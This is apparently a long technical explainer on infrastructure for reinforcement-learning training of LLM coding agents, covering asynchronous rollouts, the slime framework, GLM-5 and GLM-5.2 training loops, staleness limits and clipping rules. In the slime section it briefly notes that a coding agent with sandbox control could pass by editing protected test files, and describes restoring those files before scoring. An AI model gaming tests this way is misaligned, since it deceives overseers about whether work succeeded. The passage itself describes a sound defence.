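Tool use created an extra memory problem in that test, because other rollouts can push a rollout's KV cache out of memory while it waits for a command to finish. At the heaviest load, the cache hit rate fell to about 10% under verl's scheduler, compared with about 50% under *WAR*'s. *WAR* prioritizes rollouts with fewer expected turns to free their memory sooner, whereas Seer prioritizes the longest rollouts. Neither rule shortens the tool calls themselves.

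### Training before the batch is complete

With separate GPUs for generation and training, a synchronous system can also save time by starting the training work before generation finishes. *RolloutPipe* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sends each GRPO group to the trainer as soon as the group is complete. In one example, the first of 96 groups was ready after 200 seconds and the last after 400. Across reasoning and science tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *RolloutPipe* cut the time from the start of generation to the end of training by 30.7% to 42.3% compared with slime's synchronous mode.

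Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderSync*, start even earlier, when a single rollout has its reward. This seems impossible with GRPO, because a rollout's advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. But most of the work doesn't depend on the advantage. For each rollout $i$, the trainer has to compute a gradient $H_i$, the direction in which to change the weights to make that rollout more likely. The group's contribution to the update is

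$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}H_i = \frac{1}{K\sigma}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_iH_i-\bar r\sum_{i=1}^{K}H_i\right)$$

where $K$ is the size of the group, $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The trainer can compute each $H_i$ immediately and add it to the two running sums on the right. When the last reward arrives, only simple arithmetic remains.

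In the earlier group, two of the eight rollouts pass, so the first sum contains the gradients of those two successes, and the second contains the gradients of all eight rollouts. Subtracting 0.25 times the second sum from the first gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Dividing these weights by $\sigma$, which is about 0.43 here, gives about 1.73 and −0.58, the advantages in this version of GRPO.

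The system keeps the weights fixed until every rollout and gradient in the batch is finished. It then makes one update and sends the new weights to the generation GPUs before the next batch begins.

ThunderSync also supports on-policy distillation, in which a fixed teacher model scores each token the student model writes. These scores don't depend on a group, so the trainer can process one turn while the student's next tool call is still running.

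### What "lossless" means

"Lossless" means that, for the same rollouts and starting weights, ThunderSync produces the same update as a system that waits for the whole batch. The equation above proves this for GRPO, apart from rounding. When Kang and colleagues replayed identical batches through both systems with high-precision arithmetic, the GRPO gradients differed by about one part in two million. With the lower precision used in training, ThunderSync's gradient differed from the high-precision result by 0.96%, compared with 0.77% for the synchronous gradient.

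The proof assumes one update per batch. If a trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts, the later ones need gradients computed at weights that don't exist yet when the rollouts finish. Storing the sums of early gradients could also take up to 1.30 terabytes of ordinary memory across the four training processes for a 27-billion-parameter model.

### ThunderSync's speed-up

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash-31B on software repair. They also trained the Qwen model on terminal tasks. Each run used one machine with eight GPUs, four of them for training.

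For the Qwen model trained with GRPO on software repair, rollouts and scoring took 650 seconds per step. The synchronous baseline then needed another 646 seconds for training, while ThunderSync had only 20.5 seconds of training left, so its steps were 1.91 times as fast overall. ThunderSync reached a score of 74.01% on SWE-bench Verified after 121.3 GPU-hours, compared with 233.5 for the baseline. This score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. For the GLM model, which needs much less training work per token, the speed-up was 1.64 times.

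Many labs would see smaller gains than these because the baseline leaves the training GPUs idle during rollouts and the generation GPUs idle during training. A colocated system like Kimi's would use all eight GPUs for each phase. If both phases ran twice as fast on twice the GPUs, together they would take about 650 seconds, roughly the same as ThunderSync. Rollouts don't scale that well in practice, but a colocated baseline would probably still narrow the gap.

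ThunderSync was not meaningfully faster than asynchronous training. A system running one batch ahead achieved a speed-up of 1.89 times, and a fully asynchronous one achieved 1.90. After 128 GPU-hours, ThunderSync scored higher than the system running one batch ahead on SWE-bench Verified, by 2.47 percentage points with GRPO and 1.27 with distillation. On Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it led by 1.52 points with GRPO and 2.02 with distillation. That benchmark has only 66 tasks, so a 1.52-point lead amounts to one task.

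The system running one batch ahead also used no importance correction for its stale rollouts. The result is therefore evidence that even slightly stale data can hurt training if the trainer doesn't correct for staleness, but we can't use it to judge how ThunderSync would compare with a well-corrected asynchronous system.

### When the delay is an hour-long test

In Zhang and colleagues' formula for batch duration, better scheduling reduces queueing and the slowdown from sharing a chip, and drafting reduces the time per token. Neither changes the time spent waiting for tools, so if one rollout has to run a test suite for an hour, a synchronous batch takes at least an hour.

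ThunderSync's workload includes uneven generation and real tool calls, but the system stops ordinary commands after 120 seconds. Tool time can still add up over many short commands, but an hour-long test suite can't run as a single command. Kang and colleagues don't report how much of the 650 seconds is spent on generation and how much on tools.

Suppose one rollout in the 256-rollout batch included an hour-long test, with everything else unchanged. The synchronous step would take about 4,260 seconds and ThunderSync's about 3,620, so the speed-up would fall from 1.91 to 1.18. The training GPUs would have work for only 18% of ThunderSync's step. Overlapping rollouts with training can at most double the speed, and only when the two take equally long. In the SWE-bench experiment by Zhu and colleagues, rollouts took about 4.5 times as long as training, so overlapping all the training with rollouts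 would give at most a 1.22-fold speed-up.

Running one batch ahead would not help much either, since the next batch would still wait for its slowest rollout. A system avoids the wait only if it builds batches from whichever groups have finished. *MOLT* (2026), an asynchronous framework, works this way, so a slow tool delays only its own group. At ThunderSync's normal pace, such a system could make about five updates during the hour, but the slow group would by then be about five versions old.

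Hugging Face argues that long reasoning and agent rollouts have made synchronous loops "nearly impossible to scale". Seer is good evidence against this for long reasoning, since it roughly halved rollout time on two workloads without using stale data. Hugging Face's argument is much stronger for agents with hour-long tool calls, which neither Seer nor ThunderSync tested.

A synchronous system can still try to reduce the time spent waiting for tool calls. *BunshinRL* (2026) combines two methods. It reuses the stored result of a tool call when another rollout has made the same sequence of calls on the same task and files, and it predicts the next call and starts it while the model is still writing. Reuse could save a lot of time on a common first step, such as building an unmodified project. It would help less with the final test suite, because by then each rollout has usually changed the code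 differently and needs its own test run.

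## How Zhipu's slime separates generation from training

If generation and training run on separate GPUs, training can continue while one rollout waits for an hour-long test. Zhipu trains its coding agents this way with slime, an open-source framework it develops with researchers at Tsinghua University, where the THUDM group publishes the code. According to the project's home page, THUDM's *slime*, Zhipu used the framework for its GLM models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2. Alibaba and the social media company Xiaohongshu have built their own training systems on it.

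### The three parts of slime

The trainer runs Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large models across many GPUs. It takes finished rollouts, updates the model, and sends the new weights to the generation side. The generation side has a set of servers running SGLang, an open-source program for generating text with language models, and a router that assigns each request to a server. A data buffer between the two sides supplies tasks for new rollouts and holds finished rollouts until the trainer reads them. Hugging Face found that open-source training libraries in general have converged on this layout of two GPU pools with a buffer between them.

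Task-specific code stays outside slime's three parts. In *slime*, the July 2025 LMSYS post that introduced the framework, the developers argue against separate frameworks for mathematics, tool use and asynchronous training, because teams then have to copy every bug fix between them. An agent program sends its requests to a single web address in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a lab can train a model inside an existing coding agent without rewriting the agent.

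By default, slime reserves some GPUs for training and others for generation. THUDM's *Usage Guide* describes an option that makes both use the same GPUs, but asynchronous training requires separate ones. Whether the trainer waits for a batch of rollouts depends on where the training loop places the line that stops the program until the results arrive.

### One coding task from start to finish

slime comes with an example for coding agents, THUDM's *Coding-Agent RL*. Suppose the task is to fix a date parser that rejects 29 February.

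1. slime takes the task from the data buffer and starts a sandbox containing the project, with the bug still in it.
2. It launches Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the sandbox. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's models, but a translation layer redirects them to slime's own servers.
3. The model in training writes a tool call, such as a command that runs the parser's tests. Claude Code executes it and sends back the conversation with the output added. This repeats until the model stops calling tools.
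4. slime saves the diff, which is the list of changes to the code, and scores it.
5. The rollout's tokens go into the data buffer with the reward and a mask, which limits the update to tokens the model wrote.
6. The trainer reads the rollout as part of a batch, updates the model, and later sends out the new weights.

Scoring needs care because the agent has had full control of the sandbox. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, trained coding agents on a modified version of slime and scored each diff in a fresh container. Their system applies the diff to a clean copy of the project, restores the protected test files, and runs the tests, so the agent can't pass by editing those files. The reward is 1 only if the tests for the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

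One rollout can produce several training samples. When the conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and the model's later output depends on the summary instead of the original text. slime closes one sample at that point and starts another. A sub-agent's work also becomes a separate sample.

### Why GLM-4.5 used both modes

GLM-4.5 used the synchronous, colocated mode for mathematics, single-answer coding and general tasks. These tasks consist mostly of uninterrupted generation, so all the GPUs can generate together and then train together. Zhipu combined this mode with dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward. slime's developers helped add a command to SGLang that stops surplus rollouts and returns their partial text once there are enough useful groups, so the system can use partial rollouts too.

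Software engineering tasks are different because sandbox commands finish independently of the training schedule, and Zhipu used the asynchronous, disaggregated mode for them. In a colocated system, an agent whose command finishes during a training phase has to wait until the GPUs return to generation. With separate GPUs for generation, it can get its next tool call immediately. *GLM-4.5* presents the choice of modes as the team's observation and doesn't give the speed of either mode on either kind of task.

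*Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds for the engine that Xiaohongshu built on slime. On 16 GPUs, fully asynchronous training of a 4-billion-parameter model was 1.76 times as fast as colocated training, while a mode that trained only on data from the current policy was 1.12 times as fast. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from accepting stale data, which is possible mainly because the GPUs are separated. For a 30-billion-parameter model that also handles images and audio, fully asynchronous training was twice as fast as colocated training. All modes reached the same level of reward, but both models are much smaller than GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters.

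A disaggregated system also has to divide the GPUs between training and generation, and a poor division can waste a lot of time. Bai and colleagues ran asynchronous GRPO for 500 steps on eight GPUs. With four GPUs for each, the run took 51.5 hours on mathematics problems and 48.7 hours on problems the model could solve with a Python tool. With two GPUs for training and six for generation, the times fell to 36.4 and 39.6 hours. Responses grew longer during training, so the best division may change during a run.

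### GLM-5's training loop

*GLM-5* (February 2026) describes a Zhipu model with 744 billion parameters that uses 40 billion of them for each token. Zhipu kept reasoning training on-policy, then trained the agents in a separate, fully asynchronous stage.

In the agent stage, the generation GPUs produce rollouts continuously. When the number of finished rollouts reaches a threshold, the system sends them to the trainer as a batch. A rollout stuck in a long test joins a later batch, though the rest of its GRPO group still needs its reward. slime's public *Fully Asynchronous Rollout Example* works similarly, with a background worker that keeps starting rollouts and a trainer that collects only the finished ones.

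The trainer sends its weights to the generation servers every $K$ updates. Zhipu doesn't disclose $K$. A larger $K$ reduces the time spent on transfers but leaves the servers with older weights. With $K = 4$, for example, the servers can already be three updates behind the trainer when a rollout starts. Transfer time depends heavily on the software. hebiao064's *Efficient RL Training* describes reducing a weight transfer in slime from 60 seconds to 50 by gathering the pieces of the model in parallel, and then to 30 by combining many small requests to the servers.

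After each push, Zhipu also resets the optimizer, the part of the trainer that turns gradients into weight changes. Optimizers usually keep running averages of recent gradients to smooth out noise. Zhipu's reason is that new rollouts come from a different policy, so the trainer is solving a slightly different problem. With $K = 4$, the averages would never cover more than four gradients. It isn't clear that the reset is worth the lost smoothing, because sending out a copy doesn't change the trainer's own weights, and rollouts from the older policy keep arriving for a while. Zhipu reports no run without the reset.

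### Running each type of task as a service

The agent stage mixes software engineering, terminal tasks and web search. The software tasks alone use more than 10,000 environments, built from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. Each type of task has its own tools and scoring method, so Zhipu runs each type as an independent service with its own rollout and reward code. The services register with a central program, the Multi-Task Rollout Orchestrator, and return every rollout as a list of messages in a common format.

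The orchestrator also controls how many rollouts each task type contributes and how quickly it generates them. Otherwise, faster tasks would dominate the training data. For example, if search tasks took 5 minutes, software tasks took 40, and each type had 500 slots, 100 search rollouts and 12.5 software rollouts would finish every minute, so search would supply 89% of the training data.

Zhipu says the orchestrator supports more than 1,000 concurrent rollouts and can adjust the mix automatically during training. Moonshot reported up to 100,000 concurrent agent tasks for Kimi K2.5, though the two labs may not be counting the same thing.

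### Speeding up the slowest rollouts

Asynchronous training doesn't speed up slow rollouts, so for GLM-5 Zhipu also tried to make the slowest ones finish sooner, even where this does little for total output. Of the methods below, Zhipu reports a separate measurement only for multi-token prediction. For the others, it describes the expected benefit but doesn't compare runs with and without them.

The generation servers use FP8, a format that stores each weight in 8 bits. In GLM-4.5's version of this method, the trainer kept 16-bit weights and the system converted them before each push. With one rollout left on a server, FP8 halves the data the GPUs read for each token, from about 80 gigabytes to 40. But rounding the weights slightly changes the model's probabilities, so the importance ratios are no longer exactly 1, even for fresh rollouts.

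Multi-token prediction is a form of speculative decoding, which Seer also uses. Seer drafts from other responses in the same group, whereas GLM-5 has small extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. As with Seer, stragglers benefit most. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open-weight model, was trained to predict one extra token this way but used the same layer to draft two, which made the second token less accurate. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with three prediction layers that share one set of weights, so training is closer to how the layers are used and takes no extra memory. On a private set of prompts, GLM-5 had an average accepted length of 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The 8% difference suggests that GLM-5's drafting layers work better, but Zhipu doesn't report how much time they save during training.

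Zhipu also separates two kinds of work within generation. After a tool call, the model has to process the new text, which may be thousands of lines of test output, before it can continue. Processing this much text at once (prefill) can interrupt other rollouts that are generating text (decode) on the same server. For GLM-5, Zhipu therefore runs prefill and decode on separate servers, so decoding can continue steadily.

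GLM-5's router also avoids reprocessing earlier turns by sending every turn of a rollout to the same GPU, which holds that rollout's KV cache. If a task has 40 turns and each adds 500 tokens, the model processes 20,000 tokens in total with the cache. If every turn went to a GPU without the cache, the model would process 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,000 on the second, and so on, for a total of 410,000. The router chooses the GPU by applying a fixed formula to the rollout's ID, and it shifts the assignments slightly if some GPUs become too busy.

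This only works if the caches fit in memory. Zhipu spreads one copy of the model over eight machines, or 64 GPUs if each machine has the usual eight. Divided evenly, the 8-bit weights would take about 12 gigabytes per GPU and leave most of the memory for caches. New requests then rarely have to queue.

Finally, slime checks that the servers are working. According to THUDM's *Fault Tolerance*, it contacts each server every 10 seconds by default and stops any that doesn't answer within 5 seconds. A stopped server restarts with the correct weights after the current round of rollouts. In GLM-5's setup, the router sends retried requests to healthy servers in the meantime. The affected rollouts lose their KV caches but keep their text and sandboxes, so they can continue once another server has reprocessed the conversation.

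### Why the trainer needs the exact tokens

Agent programs work with text, but the trainer works with tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model generating one token at a time may build a word from small tokens, while the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens, follows fixed rules and may produce larger ones. If the system saves only the text and tokenizes it again for training, the tokens may differ from the ones the model generated.

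Suppose the model writes the file name `test_utils.py` as the four tokens `test`, `_`, `utils` and `.py`, but the tokenizer would split it into three. The trainer and generator have the same weights in this example, so every importance ratio should be 1.

| Position | Token the model wrote | Recorded probability | Token after re-tokenizing | Trainer's probability | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
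| 1 | `test` | 0.90 | `test` | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | `_` | 0.30 | `_utils` | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 3 | `utils` | 0.80 | `.py` | 0.95 | 1.19 |

At position 2, the trainer is comparing two different tokens, so the model wrongly appears to have become twice as likely to write the token. Every later token is also off by one position. Realigning them wouldn't completely solve the problem, because the tokens before them have changed too. A token counts as on-policy only if the trainer evaluates it after the same tokens that preceded it during generation (LMSYS, 2026).

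Tool calls make such errors more likely. A program may extract a call's arguments and then write the call back into the conversation with an extra space after a colon, so even the text changes. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes the symptoms in a training run as occasional unexplained jumps in the loss and, eventually, a crash because two lists have different lengths.

Asynchronous training makes the probabilities recorded during generation especially important. By the time a rollout reaches the trainer, the generation servers may have replaced their weights several times. Recomputing the old probabilities would require a saved copy of every version of the weights, which Zhipu considers infeasible for GLM-5. The trainer therefore uses the recorded probabilities, which are useless if they belong to different tokens from the ones it trains on.

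GLM-5's solution is a gateway between the agent programs and the generation servers. It records the ID of every token as the model writes it, while the agent programs still work with ordinary text. THUDM's *Slime Router* describes a public alternative that stores each rollout's tokens and probabilities under the corresponding text, so the trainer can look them up later. This feature needs slime's own router, but routing each rollout to a fixed server currently needs SGLang's router. Anyone who wants both has to track the tokens in their own rollout code.

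Zhipu calls exact token passing critical for asynchronous training but publishes no comparison with re-tokenizing the text. The example above is still a good reason to accept the claim, since re-tokenizing gives the trainer wrong ratios even when everything else is correct.

Even with identical tokens, the generator and the trainer can compute different probabilities, because GLM-5 uses sparse attention. Each token draws on only 2,048 selected earlier positions, and the generator and the trainer may select different ones. Zhipu tried fast selection routines that can return different results for the same input, and performance fell sharply after only a few training steps. It switched to a slower routine that always returns the same result. Zhipu says it tested this but gives no scores.

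A similar problem affects any model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. slime can record which experts the model used during generation and make the trainer use the same ones. In Relax, this slowed training by 1.9%. Zhipu decided against recording attention positions this way because storing 2,048 choices for every token would take too much storage.

### Dropping rollouts that are too stale

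GLM-5's system records every policy version that contributed to a rollout. If the oldest is $w_0$ and the current version is $w'$, the system discards the rollout when

$$w' - w_0 > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed limit. Suppose $\tau = 3$ and a rollout starts under version 10. If it reaches the trainer at version 13, the trainer can use it. At version 14 the system discards the whole rollout, even if the model wrote most of it under versions 12 and 13. All the GPU and sandbox time spent on it is lost, and since long rollouts pass through the most versions, the cut-off also limits how long a task can run in clock time.

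Zhipu doesn't disclose $\tau$. For comparison, Bai and colleagues allowed a lag of 8 versions for coding agents and 16 for mathematics. In their GRPO runs on mathematics problems, with and without a tool, nearly all the training tokens came from a policy more than one version behind the trainer, partly because a rollout that finishes early falls further behind while it waits for the rest of its group. A strict limit on lag could therefore remove fast rollouts as well as slow ones.

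For rollouts within the limit, the trainer uses the recorded probabilities to identify and ignore individual tokens on which the policy has changed too much (explained in the discussion of GLM-5.2). Zhipu says its handling of stale data makes training more stable, but it reports no results for different values of $\tau$ or for a run without the limit.

### When the sandbox crashes

A coding sandbox can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a machine running out of memory. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two succeed, three fail the tests and three crash. If the crashes count as failures, the average reward is 0.25 and each crashed rollout has an advantage of −0.25. Training would then discourage whatever the model was doing before the crash.

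Zhipu records why each rollout failed and excludes those whose environment crashed. If more than half of a group is valid, the system repeats valid rollouts to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops the whole group. In the example, five of the eight rollouts remain, so the system keeps the group.

Repeating rollouts keeps the group at its full size but can distort the average. The five valid rollouts have an average reward of 0.40. If the three copies are all failures, the average falls to 0.25, and if they include both successes, it rises to 0.50. The advantage of a success is 0.75 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Zhipu doesn't say how it chooses which rollouts to copy. Averaging only the five valid rollouts would avoid the distortion, but the trainer would have to accept groups of different sizes.

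If each sandbox had an independent 5% chance of crashing, about a third of groups would lose at least one rollout, but fewer than one in 2,000 would lose the four needed to drop the group. Crashes probably cluster within groups, though, because all eight sandboxes in a group start from the same project and may share a fault. Longer rollouts also have more time to crash.

Zhipu says the filter reduces noise and improves stability, again without a separate test. Bai and colleagues also exclude rollouts that fail because a sandbox couldn't start or the model's server was unreachable, but they don't measure the effect either.

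### When new weights arrive during a rollout

An asynchronous system also needs a way to handle unfinished rollouts when it pushes new weights. According to Bai and colleagues, standard slime aborts any generation request in progress. A request covers one turn, so the abort can cut off a tool call partway and leave half a shell command. In GLM-4.5's training, a badly formed tool call ended the rollout with a reward of zero, so a system that passed on the half-written call could penalize the model for the interruption. Saving the partial text and letting the model finish it later avoids this.

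Cutting off the request seems to be a design choice in slime rather than a limit of SGLang, the generation software. SGLang's documentation lists aborting all requests as an option for weight updates from disk, and the option is off by default.

Bai and colleagues changed slime so that it can update the weights between an agent's turns. A rollout might use version 5 for its first 12 turns and version 6 from turn 13. The model never has to stop in the middle of a tool call, and a long rollout can use newer weights before it ends. The system keeps the recorded probabilities for each part of the rollout, so the trainer can still compute the right importance ratios. GLM-5's rollouts can also span several versions, as its staleness rule shows, but Zhipu doesn't say whether the weights can change in the middle of a turn.

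The modified system ran on 64 GPUs, half for training and half for generation, with up to 256 sandboxes at once. Each rollout was limited to 300 turns and one hour. After 200 training steps with GRPO, one 30-billion-parameter model improved from 21.6% to 24.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and a version specialized for coding improved from 49.2% to 52.8%. Every training method in the comparison used the modified weight updates, so these gains don't isolate the effect of that change.

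## How GLM-5.2 was trained on single, stale rollouts

GLM-5's trainer drops rollouts that are too old, but the ones it keeps can still come from several earlier versions of the model, and each has to wait for the rest of its group. For GLM-5.2, a later model with 750 billion parameters, Zhipu trained its agents without groups. Each task gets one rollout, and the trainer can use that rollout as soon as it has a reward. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, known as SAO. Hou and Li, from Tsinghua University, developed it as interns at Zhipu.

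### Why stale data can break training

With stale rollouts, some importance ratios are far from 1 before the update even begins, and PPO's clipping, the usual safeguard, doesn't limit all of them. PPO ignores a token from a good rollout if its probability has already risen past an upper limit, and a token from a bad rollout if its probability has already fallen past a lower limit. But it sets no limit for a token from a bad rollout if its probability has risen, so a token with a ratio of 8 contributes eight times as much to the gradient as it would at a ratio of 1. A few such tokens can change the policy sharply, which makes the rollouts still in the queue even more stale.

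*Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that updates with a fixed clipping range become more brittle as staleness grows, and that the danger is greatest late in training. It argues for a range that adapts to staleness, because any fixed range will be too narrow for most tokens or too wide for the stalest ones.

Exact correction would make such limits unnecessary, but it is impractical for long rollouts. A token's ratio corrects for how likely the current policy is to write that token after the text before it, but not for whether the current policy would have produced that earlier text. Suppose an old policy opened the wrong file and spent 30 turns editing it, while the current policy would open the right one. Even if the trainer reweights every token in those 30 turns, the model is still being trained on a situation it no longer gets into.

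To correct for this as well, the trainer would have to multiply the ratios of all the tokens so far. Tong and colleagues' formula for partial rollouts does this by adding their logarithms. After 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if every ratio is 1.01, but about 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99. A few rollouts would therefore dominate each update, so most systems use the single-token ratio and accept some error.

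*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from NVIDIA, gives an upper limit on that error. The limit grows with the square of the policy's total drift over the rollout, so if the drift per token stays the same, doubling the rollout's length quadruples the limit. The real error may be much smaller, but the formula is a reason to expect stale data to cause more error on long tasks.

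PPO also measures its limit from a single old policy, but a rollout that spans several versions comes from more than one policy. One solution is to generate each rollout with a single version. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each generation worker finishes its current small batch before it loads new weights. But a worker with an hour-long rollout would run on old weights for the full hour.

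### AReaL's two policies

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao et al., 2025) describes an asynchronous system that can update the model's weights partway through a rollout. When new weights arrive, the generation servers pause, discard their KV caches, recompute them with the new weights and continue. This raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with waiting for the longest response to finish before each weight update.

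AReaL splits PPO's old policy into two. The behaviour policy is whichever version wrote the token. The proximal policy is a reference point that limits the size of the update, and AReaL uses the trainer's own weights from just before the update. For each token, the trainer maximizes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{behav}}(y_t)} \min\left(u_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right), \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(y_t)}$$

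where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $A_t$ is the token's advantage. The fraction in front corrects for staleness, while $u_t$ measures only how far the current update has moved the policy.

Suppose a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.30 now, and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. Ordinary PPO centres its limit on the outdated model, so the token's ratio is 1.5, which is already above the range, and the policy learns nothing from it. In AReaL, $u_t$ starts at 1, so the token counts with a weight of 1.5 and its probability can rise to 0.36 before clipping stops it.

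AReaL also limits staleness by controlling how many rollouts can start. If $N$ is the number of rollouts started so far, $B$ the batch size, $i$ the current policy version and $\eta$ the permitted staleness, a new rollout can start only while

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

With batches of 128 and a limit of 4, the system can start up to 1,920 rollouts by version 10. The trainer has used 1,280 of them by then, so at most 640, or five batches, are running or waiting. With a limit of 0, only one batch can be running or waiting, so the system is effectively synchronous.

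Fu and colleagues varied the limit while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems.

| Staleness limit | Ordinary PPO | With two policies | Training throughput (thousand tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 129 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 269 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 357 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 357 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 372 |
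| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 382 |
| None | 34.0 | 36.9 | 397 |

Ordinary PPO did worse at a staleness of 4 than at 8 or 16, so its failures are probably erratic and the exact numbers don't mean much. Scores with two policies followed a clearer pattern, holding up to a staleness of about 8 and then falling, so the correction helps a lot but the limit is still needed. A limit of 2 was enough to reach 90% of the unlimited throughput. I'd be wary of applying that to coding agents, because these rollouts used no tools and an hour-long test can easily take longer than two updates.

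The paper's headline speed-up of 2.77 times is for AReaL over its own synchronous mode on the smallest model. AReaL was 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as verl on models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the smallest gain on the largest model. Its final scores were within about a point of those from synchronous training.

The limit works less well for long tasks because it counts rollouts when they start. If one rollout is very slow, the trainer can keep updating on others while the slow one gets older. Gao and colleagues found that AReaL collected more long, stale rollouts for this reason. At first, AReaL learned faster than a system running one batch ahead, but it took about as long to reach the target score.

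Probably no single staleness limit is safe for every setup. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a system for Google's TPU chips, allowed a staleness of up to 32 in its main run. The average step took 45 seconds, down from 75 with a limit of 16, and reward rose faster per hour. But in a deliberately narrow test with a 3-billion-parameter model and only 10 training samples, high staleness slowed learning.

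### Clipping on both sides

AReaL limits how far each update moves the policy, but its formula puts no limit on the staleness weight in front. A token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.08 gets a weight of 8. GLM-5 and SAO deal with such tokens by dropping them. Hou and colleagues also remove the proximal policy, which saves the trainer an extra pass over the data, and compare the current policy directly with the probability recorded during generation:

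$$r_t = \exp\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t)\right)$$

The trainer then multiplies the token's contribution by

$$f(r_t) = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_\ell < r_t < 1+\epsilon_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For mathematics, Hou and colleagues set $\epsilon_\ell = 0.3$ and $\epsilon_h = 5.0$, so the trainer keeps tokens with ratios between 0.7 and 6.0. The table applies this rule to three tokens from a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.25. It also shows PPO's clipping with a range of 0.8 to 1.28, which Bai and colleagues used for GRPO.

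| Probability when written | Probability now | Ratio | Contribution with PPO's clipping | Contribution with double-sided clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 8.0 | −2.000 | 0 |

With PPO's clipping, the third token has more than five times the influence of the first. Double-sided clipping removes the third token. In a successful rollout with the same ratios, PPO would keep only the second token, while double-sided clipping would again keep only the first, because it ignores the sign of the advantage. Kimi K2.5's rule also ignores the sign.

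With this interval, a token's probability can become almost six times as high before the trainer drops the token, but can fall by only 30%. For coding agents, Hou and colleagues used 0.8 and 3.0, which gives a range of 0.2 to 4.0 and would keep the second token too. They don't explain either choice.

Dropping tokens under this rule biases the update, and the single-token ratio still can't correct for text the current policy wouldn't have written. Hou and colleagues accept this bias to get a simpler system that never needs old copies of the model. Their ratio also combines two sources of error, staleness and the small differences between the generation and training software, so it doesn't show which one pushed a token out of range.

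### Why groups fit asynchronous training badly

A rollout becomes stale while the model is writing it and while it waits for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures these separately, as generation staleness and waiting staleness. Grouping rollouts adds to waiting staleness, because finished rollouts have to wait for the slowest one in their group.

Bai and colleagues have fairly direct evidence that groups increase staleness. One of their methods starts training with groups of eight rollouts and later switches to single rollouts. Average staleness fell sharply after the switch.

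Groups are also impossible when a task happens only once, as when a user asks for help with a document and the model gets one attempt. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task whose preferred style changed during training, from cute to melodramatic to classical. SAO adapted to each change faster than a method that compared every reward with the average of the last 128, because that average still reflected the old preference for a while after each change.

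### Replacing the group with a value model

Without a group, the trainer needs another way to judge whether a reward is better than expected. SAO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. The advantage comes from how these predictions change:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

In this formula (unlike the clipping rule), $r_t$ is the reward, which is zero until the last token. $V(s_t)$ is the predicted reward before token $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much later changes count. (I have left out a discount factor, which Bai and colleagues set to 1.)

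Suppose a coding agent fails a task in three turns. For simplicity, the table treats each turn as one step and uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Turn | Predicted reward before | Predicted reward after | Change | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the bug | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Makes an edit that breaks another feature | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Stops without running the tests | 0.2 | 0 (actual reward) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

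GRPO would give all three turns the same negative advantage, which would penalize the model for finding the bug. With a good value model, most of the penalty would fall on the bad edit. This could matter a lot for tasks with hundreds of turns, where a failed rollout may contain plenty of useful work.

SAO applies the formula token by token, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens. For 10,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is about 0.99993, so a change in the prediction at the end still counts about half as much for the first token as for the last. Hou and colleagues also tried one value per turn, as in the table, but after 400 steps this scored at most 87.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% for token-level values.

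SAO skips tool output when it calculates advantages, because the model didn't write that text. It connects the last token of each tool call directly to the first token the model writes after the result, so a 5,000-line test log between them adds no steps to the calculation. The value model still processes the log before making its next prediction, so a failed test can lower the advantage of the edit that caused it.

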